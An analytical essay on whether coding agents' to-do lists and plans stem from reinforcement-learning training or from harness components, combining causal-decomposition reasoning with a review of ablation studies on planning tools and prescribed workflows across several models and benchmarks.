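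Suppose a researcher wants to use these figures to work out which of the two models is in a product. With the planning component present, both models write a list 95% of the time, so seeing one is no reason to favour either model. Without the component, the training-driven model is 4.25 times as likely to write a list (85% against 20%), and the prompt-driven model is about 5.3 times as likely not to write one (80% against 15%). One run without the component would therefore be more informative than any number of runs with it.

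The rates also limit how often the premise about the earlier model can be true of an individual plan. Suppose researchers run 100 tasks once in each of the four settings, and the results match the table exactly. With the component present, the prompt-driven model makes plans for 60 tasks before training and 95 after. Between 35 and 40 tasks must have gained a plan, because the total rose by 35 and only 40 tasks lacked one before. So for 37% to 42% of the 95 plans, the earlier checkpoint made no plan for the same task. For the training-driven model, the same calculation gives 89% to 95%.

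### From missing lists to a claim about the harness

Suppose a developer switches off the planning component and finds that the lists have vanished. It would be natural to conclude that the harness made them and that training had little to do with it. This argument has four premises of its own:

1. Without the planning component, the log contains no lists.
2. The agent has not moved its planning somewhere else.
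3. Removing the component has not disabled a way of planning that the model learned in training.
4. Before reinforcement learning, the same model would have written lists about as often with the component present.

A log can support the first premise, but counting lists by counting calls to a to-do tool makes it true automatically. An agent without the tool can't make valid calls to it, so the count would be zero for any model, including one that typed its list into an ordinary message. Y(k,h) should therefore count plans wherever they occur.

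Displacement makes the second premise false. The planning may move into hidden reasoning, a notes file, an ordinary message to the user, or a response to another prompt in the harness. The harness of Fan and colleagues asks the same model to summarise the oldest part of the conversation when the history fills 85% of the usable context. The summary prompt has headings for pending work and the next step, and the harness puts the summary back near the start of the model's input. A long run with planning switched off can therefore still include a written account of what remains to be done, displaced from one part of the harness to another.

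Displacement can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the prompt-driven model, without the component, plans visibly in 20% of runs and in its hidden reasoning in another 60%, so that its true rate is 80%. If the other three rates are correct, the harness effect after training shrinks from 75 points to 15, and the training effect without the component grows from 15 points to 75. The average effects become 55 points for training and 35 for the harness, which reverses their ranking. The interaction also changes sign, from 20 to −40, because either training or the component would now be enough to produce many of the plans.

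I think the assumption that the earlier checkpoint did less hidden planning is plausible, since reinforcement learning may have taught the model to reason at length, but a researcher would have to check it.

Codex passes its reasoning along in encrypted form, so outsiders may be unable to count the plans it contains. They can still treat the visible 20% as a minimum, so the component could be adding at most about 75 points. Moving a plan into hidden reasoning might also affect the work even if the planning rate stays the same, because the model could more easily lose track of a plan that the harness no longer repeats.

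The third premise fails when a model has learned to rely on a particular tool. For example, Fan and colleagues took away ordinary working tools (file, search and web) from Nemotron-3 30B, the smallest model they tested, and left it a shell, which can do most of the same jobs. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of the runs ended after the model called tools that were no longer there. The average run shrank from 71 turns to 15, and the share of tasks solved fell from 13.5% to 3.4%. Fan and colleagues attribute this to tool-calling patterns the model learned in training.

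In these failures, the model kept trying to read and search files in the way it had learned, so they aren't evidence that its file-reading came from the harness alone. A model that learned to plan by calling a to-do tool could fail in a similar way if the tool were removed. It might call the missing tool and get an error, or it might never start planning because it had learned to do so only when the tool was available. The experiment left the planning tool in place, so it didn't test whether models rely on that tool to the same extent.

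If a model relies strongly on the tool, the two-by-two table might be (Y00, Y01, Y10, Y11) = (5, 10, 5, 95). Removing the component from this model cuts the planning rate from 95% to 5%, which looks like strong evidence that the harness produced the lists. The rate also falls from 95% to 10% if we keep the component but go back to the checkpoint before reinforcement learning, and that looks like almost equally strong evidence that training produced them. A researcher who tried only one of these removals would attribute almost all of the planning to whatever they had removed.

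A model that had learned nothing specific to to-do tools, but had become much better at following instructions, could produce the same four rates. To tell whether a model learned to use these tools or just to follow instructions, a researcher would have to vary the request, for example by asking for a plan in unfamiliar words and without the usual tool.

### Why there is no single split

With the tool-dependent model, it is hard to say what share of the lists the harness produced. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, Lewontin (2006, first published 1974) illustrates the general problem with an example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. But if one lays the bricks and the other prepares the mortar, comparing the volumes of brick and mortar doesn't tell us who contributed more. Lewontin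 was writing about genes and environments, and he concluded that when causes interact to produce an event, we can't assign each of them a share of it.

After training, and with the component present, the prompt-driven model produces plans for 95 of the 100 tasks. At least 35 of those plans are missing without the training, and at least 75 are missing without the component. These figures add up to 110, but there are only 95 plans, so at least 15 must have needed both. We can't tell from the data whether to credit those plans to training or to the harness.

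The problem also appears when we add the two causes one at a time. If training comes first, it raises the prompt-driven model's rate from 5% to 20%, and the component then raises it to 95%. This gives training 15 points and the harness 75. If the component comes first, it raises the rate to 60%, and training adds the remaining 35 points. The total is 90 either way:

Y11 − Y00 = T_0 + H_1 = H_0 + T_1 = T_0 + H_0 + I

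Whichever cause comes second gets credit for the whole interaction. Averaging over both orders gives each cause half of it, which produces the table's figures of 25 and 65. Averaging is only a convention, though a reasonable one because it treats the two causes alike.

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested an agent with all 32 combinations of five prompt-based components, including planning, tools and memory. Liu then calculated each component's Shapley value, which is its contribution averaged over every possible order of adding the components. The study measured how well the agent answered questions, not how often it planned, so it is a precedent only for the method.

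One comparison from Liu shows how an average can hide opposite effects. It adds a prompt to an agent that already had tools, asking the agent to evaluate its own work after each step. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely answers match the correct ones. The prompt lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.212 with an 8-billion-parameter model and raised it from 0.369 to 0.441 with a 70-billion-parameter model. These changes of −0.072 and +0.072 average to zero. The exact cancellation is probably luck, since the larger model's scores come from one pass through 100 questions, though the smaller model's drop held up across ten repetitions.

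Averaging over both orders also assumes that a harness with the planning component and one without it deserve equal weight. If the component is present in a fraction q of the sessions we care about, the average effect of training is

T(q) = T_0 + q · I

For the prompt-driven model, the average effect of training is 35 points when every session has the component, 25 points when half do and 17 points when one in ten does. When OpenAI made Codex's planning tool opt-in, it presumably lowered q, the share of sessions with the component, for Codex users. The average effect of training on their plans could then have changed immediately, even though the model's weights had not.

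Lewontin makes the same point about heredity, that an analysis of this sort is local because it depends on which genes and environments are common in the population. *Diversity and its causes*, a later discussion of his work, discusses which mix of genes and environments should count as standard. It could be a uniform mix, one that suits the researcher's interests, or whatever mix history has produced. Someone studying coding agents has much the same choice, and I don't see an obviously correct answer.

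The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. The epidemiological guide *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* warns that researchers can measure an effect as a difference or a ratio, and that an interaction is a departure from whichever model they have chosen. When the component is present, training adds 35 points to the prompt-driven model's rate instead of 15, but multiplies that rate by only about 1.6 instead of 4. Part of the reason is that a model that starts at 60% can gain at most 40 points. The claim that the harness amplifies the effect of training may therefore be true in points and false as a ratio.

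The question can often still be answered. If Y10 for the prompt-driven model were 40 instead of 20, the interaction would be zero, and training would add 35 points and the component 55 in either order. Even with the interaction, training adds 15 to 35 points to that model and the component adds 55 to 75, so the component matters more in either order. For the training-driven model, training adds 80 to 85 points and the component adds 5 to 10, so it is reasonable to say that training was mostly responsible. Which one matters more depends on the order only for the tool-dependent model, where training adds 0 to 85 points and the component adds 5 to 90.

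It seems best to report all four rates and treat any split as an optional summary. Lewontin likewise held that biologists should study the full table of outcomes for each combination of genes and environment, called the norm of reaction.

### Three problems that share a name

People might say that the harness "confounds" a claim about training in three rather different situations. In one, the model and the harness change together between releases. This is confounding in the usual statistical sense, where something other than the cause under study differs between the groups and also affects the outcome. Let q_0 be the fraction of sessions with a planning component under the old model and q_1 the fraction under the new one. Suppose for simplicity that the two models differ only in reinforcement learning. The average planning rate for model k is Y(k,0) + q_k · H_k, so the change that an observer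 would see is

T_0 + q_1 · I + (q_1 − q_0) · H_0

The last term has nothing to do with training. It is zero only if the component is equally common under both models or had no effect on the old model.

This term can be large enough to reverse the apparent effect of training. Suppose the old checkpoint of the prompt-driven model always had the component and the new one never does. Training raised the planning rate in both harnesses, by 15 points without the component and 35 with it, but the observer sees the rate fall from 60% to 20% and might conclude that training made the model less inclined to plan. Claude Code's defaults now differ in this direction, since only the older models get to-do tools. If the component had instead arrived with the new model, the observer would have seen a rise from 5% to 95% and might have credited training with all 90 points.

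A single log can't show whether training or the harness explains the list in it, because it provides no comparison at all, not even a biased one. The log is one run from one cell of the table, and the other three cells are blank. A thousand more logs from the same model and harness would give a very precise estimate of Y11 but no information about the other three cells.

The question of whether training or the harness produced a plan may also have the wrong form. Lewontin distinguishes between finding out which of two mutually exclusive causes was at work and analysing causes that worked together. Some questions about a log are of the first kind. In Cursor's plan mode, for example, either the user or the model typed the third step of the plan, and a record of the edits would show who did. But if the model wrote the step in response to a planning prompt, the weights and the prompt both contributed,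 so there may be no either-or answer. We can still usefully ask whether the step would have appeared with different weights or a different prompt.

In the remaining case, the planning tool was present during reinforcement learning. Running the old and new checkpoints in identical harnesses removes harness differences between releases, but it can't separate the tool's effect on training from the effects of the rest of the training. Comparing the new checkpoint with a third one, trained in the same way but without the tool, shows that effect. The figures below are invented and extend the example of the prompt-driven model.

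| Checkpoint | Component absent at test | Component present at test |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5 | 60 |
| After reinforcement learning without the component | 10 | 65 |
| After reinforcement learning with the component | 20 | 95 |

A researcher with only the top and bottom rows would correctly find that training added 35 points when the component was present at test. But they would be wrong to conclude that rewarding a model for passing tests adds 35 points in general, because reinforcement learning without the component added only 5. The other 30 points depended on having the component in the training harness. That gain is an effect of both training and the harness, because it is in the weights but a different training harness would not have put it there.

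For most commercial models, outsiders don't know which of these rows applies. Fan and colleagues mention earlier exposure to tool interfaces as one reason, apart from size, why the models in their experiment may have behaved differently. A harness can also affect a model's weights less directly. Liu and colleagues raise the possibility that developers fine-tune models on successful benchmark runs. SWE-agent and similar harnesses put a plan in the system prompt, so a model fine-tuned on their runs could learn the prescribed order of work. If the model then followed that order in a bare harness, its behaviour would be a product of training, but the order would have come from a prompt written for an earlier agent.

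## What happens when the planning tool is removed

People who use a coding agent in its normal harness see one of the four planning rates, that of the finished model with the planning component present. Removing the component gives a second rate. Fan and colleagues did this with four models, in what appears to be the most careful ablation of a to-do tool so far. They measured how many tasks each model solved and what the runs cost, but they did not count plans, so their results don't show how the component affects the planning rate.

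### One harness, with planning on and off

Every run uses the same loop, with a limit of 300 steps per task. The planning component described earlier consists of instructions, a first-turn reminder, the `update_plan` tool and the returned plan, and the researchers switch all four on or off together. Everything else stays the same, including the tools for reading, searching and editing files, the automatic checks after each edit, and the method for shortening long histories.

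Three of the models belong to Nvidia's Nemotron-3 family and have 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters. Fan and colleagues treat the size of these models as a rough measure of capability. The fourth, Mistral-Medium-3.5, has 128 billion parameters and comes from Mistral AI, so it gives some check on whether the findings apply beyond one family. Each model attempted every task in SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1 once with planning and once without.

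In each cell below, the first figure is with planning on and the second is with planning off. Costs are averages per task.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified: solved | SWE-bench Verified: cost | Terminal-Bench 2.1: solved | Terminal-Bench 2.1: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% → 13.6% | $0.09 → $0.02 | 13.5% → 9.0% | $0.14 → $0.08 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% → 46.6% | $0.34 → $0.25 | 28.1% → 28.1% | $0.28 → $0.38 |
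| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% → 67.8% | $2.33 → $3.31 | 44.9% → 46.1% | $2.43 → $2.52 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% → 69.0% | $3.14 → $4.65 | 37.1% → 39.3% | $2.22 → $3.71 |

Fan and colleagues used an exact McNemar test to judge which differences in success might be luck. The test counts only tasks that a model solved in one condition but not the other. Suppose a model solves b tasks only with planning and c tasks only without it. If planning makes no difference, b should look like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. They also adjusted for having tested four models on each benchmark.

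The only significant difference of the eight was the 30B model's drop on SWE-bench Verified, from 126 solved issues to 68 without the planning tool. That result looks very secure. Even if no issue was solved in both conditions, 126 of the 194 solved issues would have been solved only with the tool, and chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in 10,000 tries. On Terminal-Bench, the same model went from 12 solved tasks to 8, the largest gap on that benchmark. The strongest evidence that gap could provide is four tasks solved only with the tool and none solved only without it, and chance would produce a split that uneven one time in eight, counting both directions. So none of the planning comparisons on Terminal-Bench could have been significant.

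Similar totals can also hide many issues that the model solved only with planning or only without it. The 120B model solved 13 more SWE-bench issues without planning than with it. If it had also solved without planning every issue it solved with planning, this difference would have been statistically significant. It wasn't, so the model must have solved at least nine issues only with planning and at least 22 only without it. Either planning or chance changed the outcome on each of these issues.

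### The smallest model stops before it edits anything

When Fan and colleagues switched planning off, the 30B model's median run length on SWE-bench Verified fell from 40 turns to 5. The model finished 68.6% of runs without editing a file, compared with 27.8% when planning was on. Most of these runs ended while the model was still looking for the relevant code. The researchers had another model, GPT-5.5, label what the agent was doing at each turn, and three people who checked the labels on a sample of 200 runs agreed with about 94% of them.

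With planning on, the 30B model edited code in 361 of 500 runs and solved the issue in about 35% of those. With planning off, it edited code in only 157 runs but solved the issue in about 43% of them. Planning more than doubled the number of attempted fixes but did not make the average fix any better. The share of edited runs that solved the issue was probably lower with planning because a model that stops early without planning mostly attempts fixes that are easy to find. A little over a quarter of the roughly 200 extra runs with an edit solved the issue.

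A run lasts only as long as the model keeps calling tools. With planning on, a reminder before every turn shows the model its unfinished steps, which may lead it to continue. In that case the plan would be guiding the model, since a list with nothing left on it would have led the model to stop. But the reminder also includes an instruction to update the plan as the model progresses, and that instruction could prompt another tool call whatever the list contained. If so, a standing instruction to keep working until the tests pass might have helped the 30B model just as much. The comparison between planning on and planning off can't distinguish between these explanations.

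### The larger models check their work for longer

The 550B model and Mistral almost always edited something on SWE-bench Verified, with or without planning, but their runs were longer without it. The median rose from 74 turns to 108 for the 550B model and from 53 to 68 for Mistral. Fan and colleagues found that the models spent most of the extra turns verifying edits they had already made, and conclude that planning helps these models stop. A plausible reason is that a completed list gives the model a clear point at which to finish.

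They call the extra verification redundant, which seems fair on these figures. It added about $0.98 per issue with the 550B model and $1.51 with Mistral. The 550B model solved ten more issues without planning and Mistral solved two more, but neither difference is significant. Even if the extra verification accounts for all of these, each additional solved issue cost about $49 with the 550B model and nearly $380 with Mistral. For the 30B model, where planning raised success, each additional solved issue cost about 60 cents.

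Other results fit this pattern less well. On Terminal-Bench, the 550B model's median run took 38 turns without planning and 47 with it, while cost hardly changed. The 120B model's results fit even less well. On SWE-bench Verified, it finished without an edit in 24.4% of runs with planning and 15.6% without, the opposite of the 30B model's pattern, and planning made its runs more expensive. On Terminal-Bench, planning cut its cost by about 26%, mainly by shortening the longest runs. Fan and colleagues say that planning helps weak models with accuracy and saves money with strong ones. This describes the weakest and strongest models on SWE-bench Verified quite well, but the 120B model's results don't fall neatly between theirs.

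### What the ablation leaves open

The ablation removes the whole component, so it can't show which part mattered. The effect on the 30B model might depend on all four parts, or only on the text that appears before every turn. A to-do tool without reminders could therefore have much less effect than this component did, even though users would see similar lists.

The model still has guidance when planning is switched off, because the base prompt sets out a five-step workflow. The experiment therefore compares the workflow plus a maintained list with the workflow alone. A model that can follow the workflow reliably may gain little from a list. The workflow also includes verification "when appropriate", which might explain some of the long checking by the larger models.

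Model size is a poor stand-in for training, so comparing the three Nemotron models can't show that larger models have learned to plan for themselves and no longer need the tool. Nemotron-3 120B and Mistral-Medium-3.5 have similar numbers of parameters, yet with planning on they solved 44.0% and 68.6% of SWE-bench issues, respectively. Switching planning off cut the cost of running Nemotron-3 120B by about a quarter and raised that of Mistral-Medium-3.5 by about half. The experiment can't measure the effect of training, because all four are finished models and it included no checkpoint from before reinforcement learning.

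There are at least three possible reasons why success barely changed for the larger models. They may plan in their reasoning when the tool is missing, which would be displacement. They may have learned good routines that make a plan unnecessary. Or many of these tasks may not need a plan. Counting plans with and without the tool would help separate the first explanation from the others, but neither the success rates nor the labels provide that count. On SWE-bench Verified, the labels cover finding code, reproducing the bug, fixing it, verifying the fix and everything else, so a plan written in an ordinary message has no category of its own.

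Fan and colleagues tested planning only with a context budget of 128,000 tokens, the largest in their study. A list that the harness sends back every turn might be more useful when the model can see less of its history. They also relied on single runs, which can mislead. In Liu's study of prompt components, an 8-billion-parameter model with planning, tools, structured reasoning and self-evaluation scored 0.254 on the first pass through 100 questions, the third-best score of all 32 combinations. Over ten repetitions it averaged 0.170, the lowest of the eleven averages that Liu lists. Fan and colleagues' SWE-bench results should be steadier because they cover 500 issues, but Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100 tasks.

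### A planning instruction without a tool

Liu's results on planning itself seem at first to contradict the 30B result. The planning component in this study is a 295-character instruction in the system prompt to work out what information is still needed and the most efficient way to find it. There is no to-do tool, and nothing stores the plan. The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

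The other four components can be on or off in 16 combinations, each of which can be tested with and without the planning instruction. On HotpotQA, adding the instruction lowered the 8B model's score in 15 of the 16 comparisons and the 70B model's score in 12. The average loss was 0.033 for the 8B model and 0.019 for the 70B model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Shapley value, which weights the comparisons differently, was −0.029 for the 8B model, with a 95% interval from −0.055 to −0.003. One larger loss was on GSM8K, where the 8B model solved 42 of 100 problems with every component except planning, and 24 when Liu added it.

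Most of these comparisons rest on single runs, but average scores were also lower with planning when some HotpotQA settings were repeated ten times. Adding planning to an agent that had only tools lowered the average from 0.233 to 0.222, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding it to an agent with tools and structured reasoning lowered the average from 0.215 to 0.181. Liu calls this kind of drop interference between components and suggests that they crowd one another in the prompt, though the study doesn't confirm a mechanism.

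Liu also predicted that planning would be an unhelpful extra for a small model on a coding task, as it was for the 8B model on maths. Instead, planning helped the 30B Nemotron model by keeping its runs going. The difference in run length probably explains much of this contrast. Liu's agents had at most four reasoning steps, with up to 256 new tokens in each, so planning couldn't help them in the same way. It could still hurt them by using some of those limited steps and tokens on strategy. Liu acknowledges that planning might have different effects over longer tasks, and that a tool or an external store might behave differently from a prompt.

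The two studies agree better on stronger models. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.396 on HotpotQA with tools alone and 0.398 with all five components, so adding planning and the other three components together made almost no difference. That was a single run on short questions, so it only weakly supports the idea that capable models don't need help planning for long ones.

### Help that still works for strong models

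On longer tasks, strong models can gain a great deal from a harness that keeps track of the work. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added a manager and an auditor to an existing coding agent, usually Claude Code. The manager keeps a record of requirements, files and established facts, and sets one subtask at a time. An executor carries out each subtask without the history of earlier rounds. The auditor, which has read-only access, inspects the result, and the manager uses its report to update the record before choosing the next subtask. This can repeat for up to 25 rounds.

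With Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus as the model in every role, the share of WeaveBench tasks completed rose from 51.8% with plain Claude Code to 80.7%. WeaveBench has 114 tasks that mix graphical applications with the command line. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, success rose from 69.7% to 77.2%, averaged over three runs per task, and the system used 24% fewer tokens. The Terminal-Bench result is more relevant here because Fan and colleagues used the same benchmark. Qwen started well above any of their models and still improved, so even a model with a high success rate can benefit from outside support.

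The evidence with Claude Opus 4.7 is thinner. On 34 desktop tasks from the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark, Ma and colleagues report a rise from 20.6% to 35.3% in their results table, but from 20.0% to 34.3% in the abstract. Both pairs of figures fit a rise from 7 completed tasks to 12, out of 34 in the table and 35 in the abstract. Even if the new harness completed every task that the baseline did, a gain of five tasks falls just short of statistical significance. The interface also changed along with the task management, since the baseline worked through single graphical actions and the new harness could use the command line as well. On 17 game tasks from WeaveBench, Opus scored higher on 12 with the new harness, its average score rose from 0.680 to 0.809, and its token use fell by about a third.

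The manager's record resembles a to-do list, except that the manager marks an item completed only if the auditor has found evidence for it. In an ordinary to-do tool, the model that does the work also marks it completed. In one WeaveBench task, the agent had to apply heading styles to a document through LibreOffice. Plain Claude Code edited the underlying file directly, stopped when the headings looked right and scored 0. With the added roles, the executor followed the required procedure, the auditor confirmed the style of all 15 headings, and the score was 0.89.

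Another case looks more like planning. The agent had to repair a spreadsheet formula and keep screenshots from before and after the repair. Plain Claude Code changed the file before it had taken all the "before" screenshots. In the other run, the manager's record listed the missing screenshots as pending, and the next executor took them before starting the repair. That run scored 0.87, compared with 0.45 for plain Claude Code. Taking the screenshots in time seems to have depended on a record of what remained to be done, though this is a single pair of runs that Ma and colleagues chose as an illustration.

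The reported results compare the complete system with the plain agent, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the record, the fresh contexts or the auditor. The auditor seems a strong candidate. It used 19% to 38% of the system's tokens, depending on the benchmark, while the manager used 2% to 8%. The full system also used more computation on some tasks, including 2.3 times the baseline's tokens on WeaveBench. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, planning saved money by reducing the time strong models spent checking their own edits. These findings are compatible if a few more checks by the same agent add little, while an independent check in a fresh context catches mistakes.

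Removing a separate planner also caused a large loss in *AblateCell* (2026), which describes an agent that reproduces the results of software for modelling cells and then runs ablations on that software. The agent normally divides the work between a planner and an executor. Merging them into one agent cut task success from 88.9% to 65.4%, averaged over three repositories, and raised the average cost from $6.30 to $9.80. The paper attributes this to the single agent struggling to manage its context and to keep planning apart from execution. Merging two agents with separate contexts is a bigger change than removing a list, so this loss is a poor guide to what would happen if a developer removed `update_plan`.

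### Tests on commercial agents

Outside research harnesses, the evidence on to-do tools is much weaker. *Warp scores 71% on SWE-bench Verified* describes a to-do tool in Warp's coding agent. The agent could record and update a list, and the developers could guide it to write one at the start, once it had gathered the context it needed. Warp later reported that its agent now created task lists automatically, and that its baseline score on the benchmark had improved by 2% since the change. If that means two percentage points, it is ten issues, the same size as the 550B model's difference in the other direction. Warp doesn't describe a controlled comparison, and since the earlier agent could already keep a list, the improvement may come from making lists more often rather than from adding the tool.

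Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* describes running the company's agent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with only the shell and basic tools to read, write and edit files. The score changed "very little". Verdent concluded that the benchmark isn't very sensitive to an agent's tools, but says that its full set clearly improves real engineering work. Verdent has a commercial reason to prefer this explanation, but it could be right. If so, the null results for the larger models on SWE-bench Verified are weaker evidence that planning tools don't help, because a useful planning tool might not raise the score there either.

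*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) reports a better-controlled test of the same kind. In one condition, the researchers disabled every built-in tool in Claude Code and gave the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a single tool for running Python and shell code. This should have removed the to-do tools. Claude Code supplies them to that model by default, although the researchers don't include them in their list of its normal tools. Across 100 SWE-bench issues with three runs each, the pass rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than with the usual tools and the cost was 14% higher. Neither difference was significant. The researchers trace the extra cost to awkward file editing through scripts and to long failed runs, so there is no reason to attribute it to the missing to-do list.

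They also tested Codex with GPT-5.5, and again the pass rate hardly changed. But in that test, part of the restriction was only an instruction in the prompt, so `update_plan` may have remained available.

Comparisons between whole harnesses give a similar result for success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models on 642 tasks in three harnesses, one of which, mini-swe-agent, has only a shell tool and therefore no to-do tool. The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. One model, Inkling, was an exception and did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in a harness called Pi than in the other two. Because Inkling did better in mini-swe-agent, the lack of a to-do tool can't by itself explain its poor result in Pi. Token use varied more than success. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task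 in mini-swe-agent as in Pi, although these harnesses also differ in their file tools and in how long they let a command run.

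## What happens when the written plan is removed or altered

Fan and colleagues removed a to-do tool but left a general workflow in the prompt. Liu and colleagues instead altered the bug-fixing plan in SWE-agent's system prompt. They deleted, shortened, extended, reordered or repeated the plan while keeping the rest of the harness the same. This comes close to the test of plan-guided conduct described earlier, in which an experimenter sets the plan and checks whether the actions change with it.

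Four models each attempted 497 issues from SWE-bench Verified in eight settings. The models were GPT-5 mini, Devstral-small, DeepSeek-V3 (a general-purpose model) and DeepSeek-R1 (a reasoning model). The settings were the standard plan, no plan, two plans with a phase missing, two with a phase added, one with the phases in a different order, and the standard plan with regular reminders.

The current version of the study counts 21,120 runs, up from 16,991 in the first. The new total exactly matches four models each attempting 528 tasks (the 497 issues and 31 from a harder benchmark) ten times. Those ten attempts would be three with the standard plan and one in each other setting. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from counting repeat runs.

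### From actions to a compliance score

The standard plan has four phases: navigate, reproduce, patch and validate. A program assigns each action to a phase. Inspecting files counts as navigation, and editing the application's code counts as patching. Writing or running a new test counts as reproduction before the agent edits the code and as validation afterward. Running tests already in the repository counts as regression testing, which is outside the standard plan. Remaining actions, such as checking dependencies, go into a general category.

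Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand without seeing the program's labels, and agreement was almost perfect (Fleiss' κ of 0.99, where 1 is complete agreement). They drew the sample from the first occurrence of each planned phase, so the check is weaker for actions that the program placed outside the plan.

The compliance score combines three numbers:

C = the share of the plan's phases that occur at least once

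O = the share of the plan's phases that first occur in the right order

F = the number of phases in the plan, divided by the number of different phases that are in the plan, the run or both

compliance = (C · O · F)^(1/3)

In one example, the agent navigates in steps 1 to 3, patches the code at step 4 and submits. Two of the four phases occur, so C = 0.5. Those two are in the right order, so O is also 2/4 = 0.5. Nothing falls outside the plan, so F = 1. The score is the cube root of 0.25, or about 0.63.

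Skipping a phase lowers both coverage and order, so it lowers the score more than misplacing one does. An agent that completes all four phases but starts reproducing the bug before it navigates gets (1 · 0.75 · 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91. An agent that completes them in order and also runs the existing tests gets 0.93, because F falls to 4/5. Running the existing tests is good practice, so a lower score doesn't always mean worse work. A model that already had the same habits would score well without having read the plan, so a high score isn't proof that the agent followed it.

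### With the standard plan and without it

With the standard plan, Devstral-small nearly always went through the phases in order, but its actions outside the plan lowered its overall score. GPT-5 mini often ran the existing tests too, and usually skipped reproduction. DeepSeek-V3 rarely went outside the plan, with a fidelity of 0.99, but it often skipped phases or took them in the wrong order. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest compliance. Runs averaged 86 distinct actions for Devstral-small, 38 for GPT-5 mini, 15 for DeepSeek-V3 and 14 for DeepSeek-R1.

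Devstral-small and R1 had significantly higher compliance on the issues they resolved. V3 showed a weaker trend in the same direction and GPT-5 mini showed the opposite trend, but neither was significant. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), which uses the same score, also reports higher compliance in successful runs. But a difficult issue could make an agent both abandon the plan and fail, so these correlations are poor evidence that following the plan helps. GPT-5 mini's correlation may be reversed because, as noted earlier, it skips reproduction more often on easier issues.

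Removing the plan is a better test. The prompt then asks for little more than changes that satisfy the issue's requirements. Devstral-small still mostly follows the standard workflow, while V3 and R1 tend to go straight from navigation to a patch. GPT-5 mini follows much of the workflow but often skips reproduction. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini solved only slightly fewer issues than with the plan, while the drop was larger for V3 and largest for R1.

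A plausible explanation is that a written plan makes less difference to a model that already has the habits it describes. R1 doesn't fit this explanation well, since it was also the model that followed the plan least. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan can focus a model's reasoning even when the model doesn't follow it closely, and that without one, R1 settles on a patch too early.

Each model also solved some issues only without the plan: 34 for GPT-5 mini, 28 for Devstral-small, 23 for V3 and 11 for R1. Liu and colleagues read these runs and found a common pattern. With the plan, the model wrote a faulty reproduction test and then kept failing to make its patch pass, whereas without the plan it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. They suspect that some of these patches came from memory of the benchmark. Whether or not they did, the plan appears to have changed what the model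 did in these runs for the worse.

### Plans with phases missing, added or moved

The table compares success with that under the standard plan.

| Change | Devstral-small | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction removed | Clear drop | Clear drop | Drop | Larger drop |
| Validation removed | Smaller drop than without reproduction | Large drop | Slight drop | Lowest success of the four |
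| Regression tests added at start and end | Very small drop | Very small drop | Larger drop | Very low success |
| Summary of changes added at end | Little change | Little change | Little change | Large drop |

The reproduction row has some of the study's best evidence that plans guide behavior. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often reproduced the bug even when the plan omitted that phase, but less consistently than with no plan. An incomplete plan therefore seems to discourage a step that the model would otherwise take by default. This would explain why the two models' success fell more with the incomplete plan than with none.

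Devstral-small may have kept validating without being told to, which would explain its smaller loss when the plan omitted the validation phase. Its fidelity in this setting was about 0.65, which for a three-phase plan means that a typical run contained one or two kinds of action outside the plan, and one of them was probably validation. This explanation is simpler than that of Liu and colleagues, who take the smaller loss as a sign that the model had seen the benchmark in training, since it could write correct patches without validating them.

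V3 had more trouble with the added regression tests than the two models that already ran such tests. The tests produced long output early in the run, and Liu and colleagues think this led V3 to work on setting up the test environment instead of looking for the bug.

The reordered plan tells the agent to patch the code first and reproduce the bug afterwards. V3 often did go straight from navigation to the patch, and the number of issues it resolved rose from 191 to 196. But V3 does much the same without a plan, so it may not have been following this one. Devstral-small, which mostly kept to its usual order, scored about 0.75 for order, the score for a run that completes all four phases but reproduces the bug before patching. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents put effective workflows ahead of the prescribed order. Habit would explain the result equally well, whether or not the usual order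 was more effective.

The reordered plan is also hard to score because the coding rules, read literally, count any new test after a patch as validation. An agent that followed the plan perfectly could therefore appear to have skipped reproduction.

In the last setting, the harness repeats the standard plan every five steps. All four models solved more issues with these reminders, but compliance improved only for V3 and stayed about the same for the other three. Liu and colleagues say the reminders keep agents from drifting into side tasks such as exploring unrelated directories. The compliance score counts that exploration as ordinary navigation, so it may miss this benefit. As with the reminders in Fan and colleagues' harness, a regular message without the plan might have helped just as much.

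### How much of this is chance

The three runs with the standard plan show how much results vary when the plan stays the same. GPT-5 mini had the same outcome in all three runs on 401 issues, V3 on 323, Devstral-small on 308 and R1 on 287. The outcome varied on about a fifth of the issues for GPT-5 mini and more than two-fifths for R1.

Whenever three runs don't all agree on an issue, two of the three pairs disagree. Pairs of V3's runs must therefore have differed on well over 100 issues on average. With that many outcomes changing at random, the totals would typically differ by about ten, so V3's gain of five from the reordered plan is no evidence of an improvement.

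Liu and colleagues also found statistically significant differences between repeat runs, using McNemar's test, and treat this as confirmation that the agents are nondeterministic. But if each issue's outcome varied independently, the number of issues solved only in the first run would usually be close to the number solved only in the second. A significant difference suggests that one run went better overall, perhaps because a provider had changed how it served the model. A similar change could look like the effect of a new plan, especially in settings with only one run.

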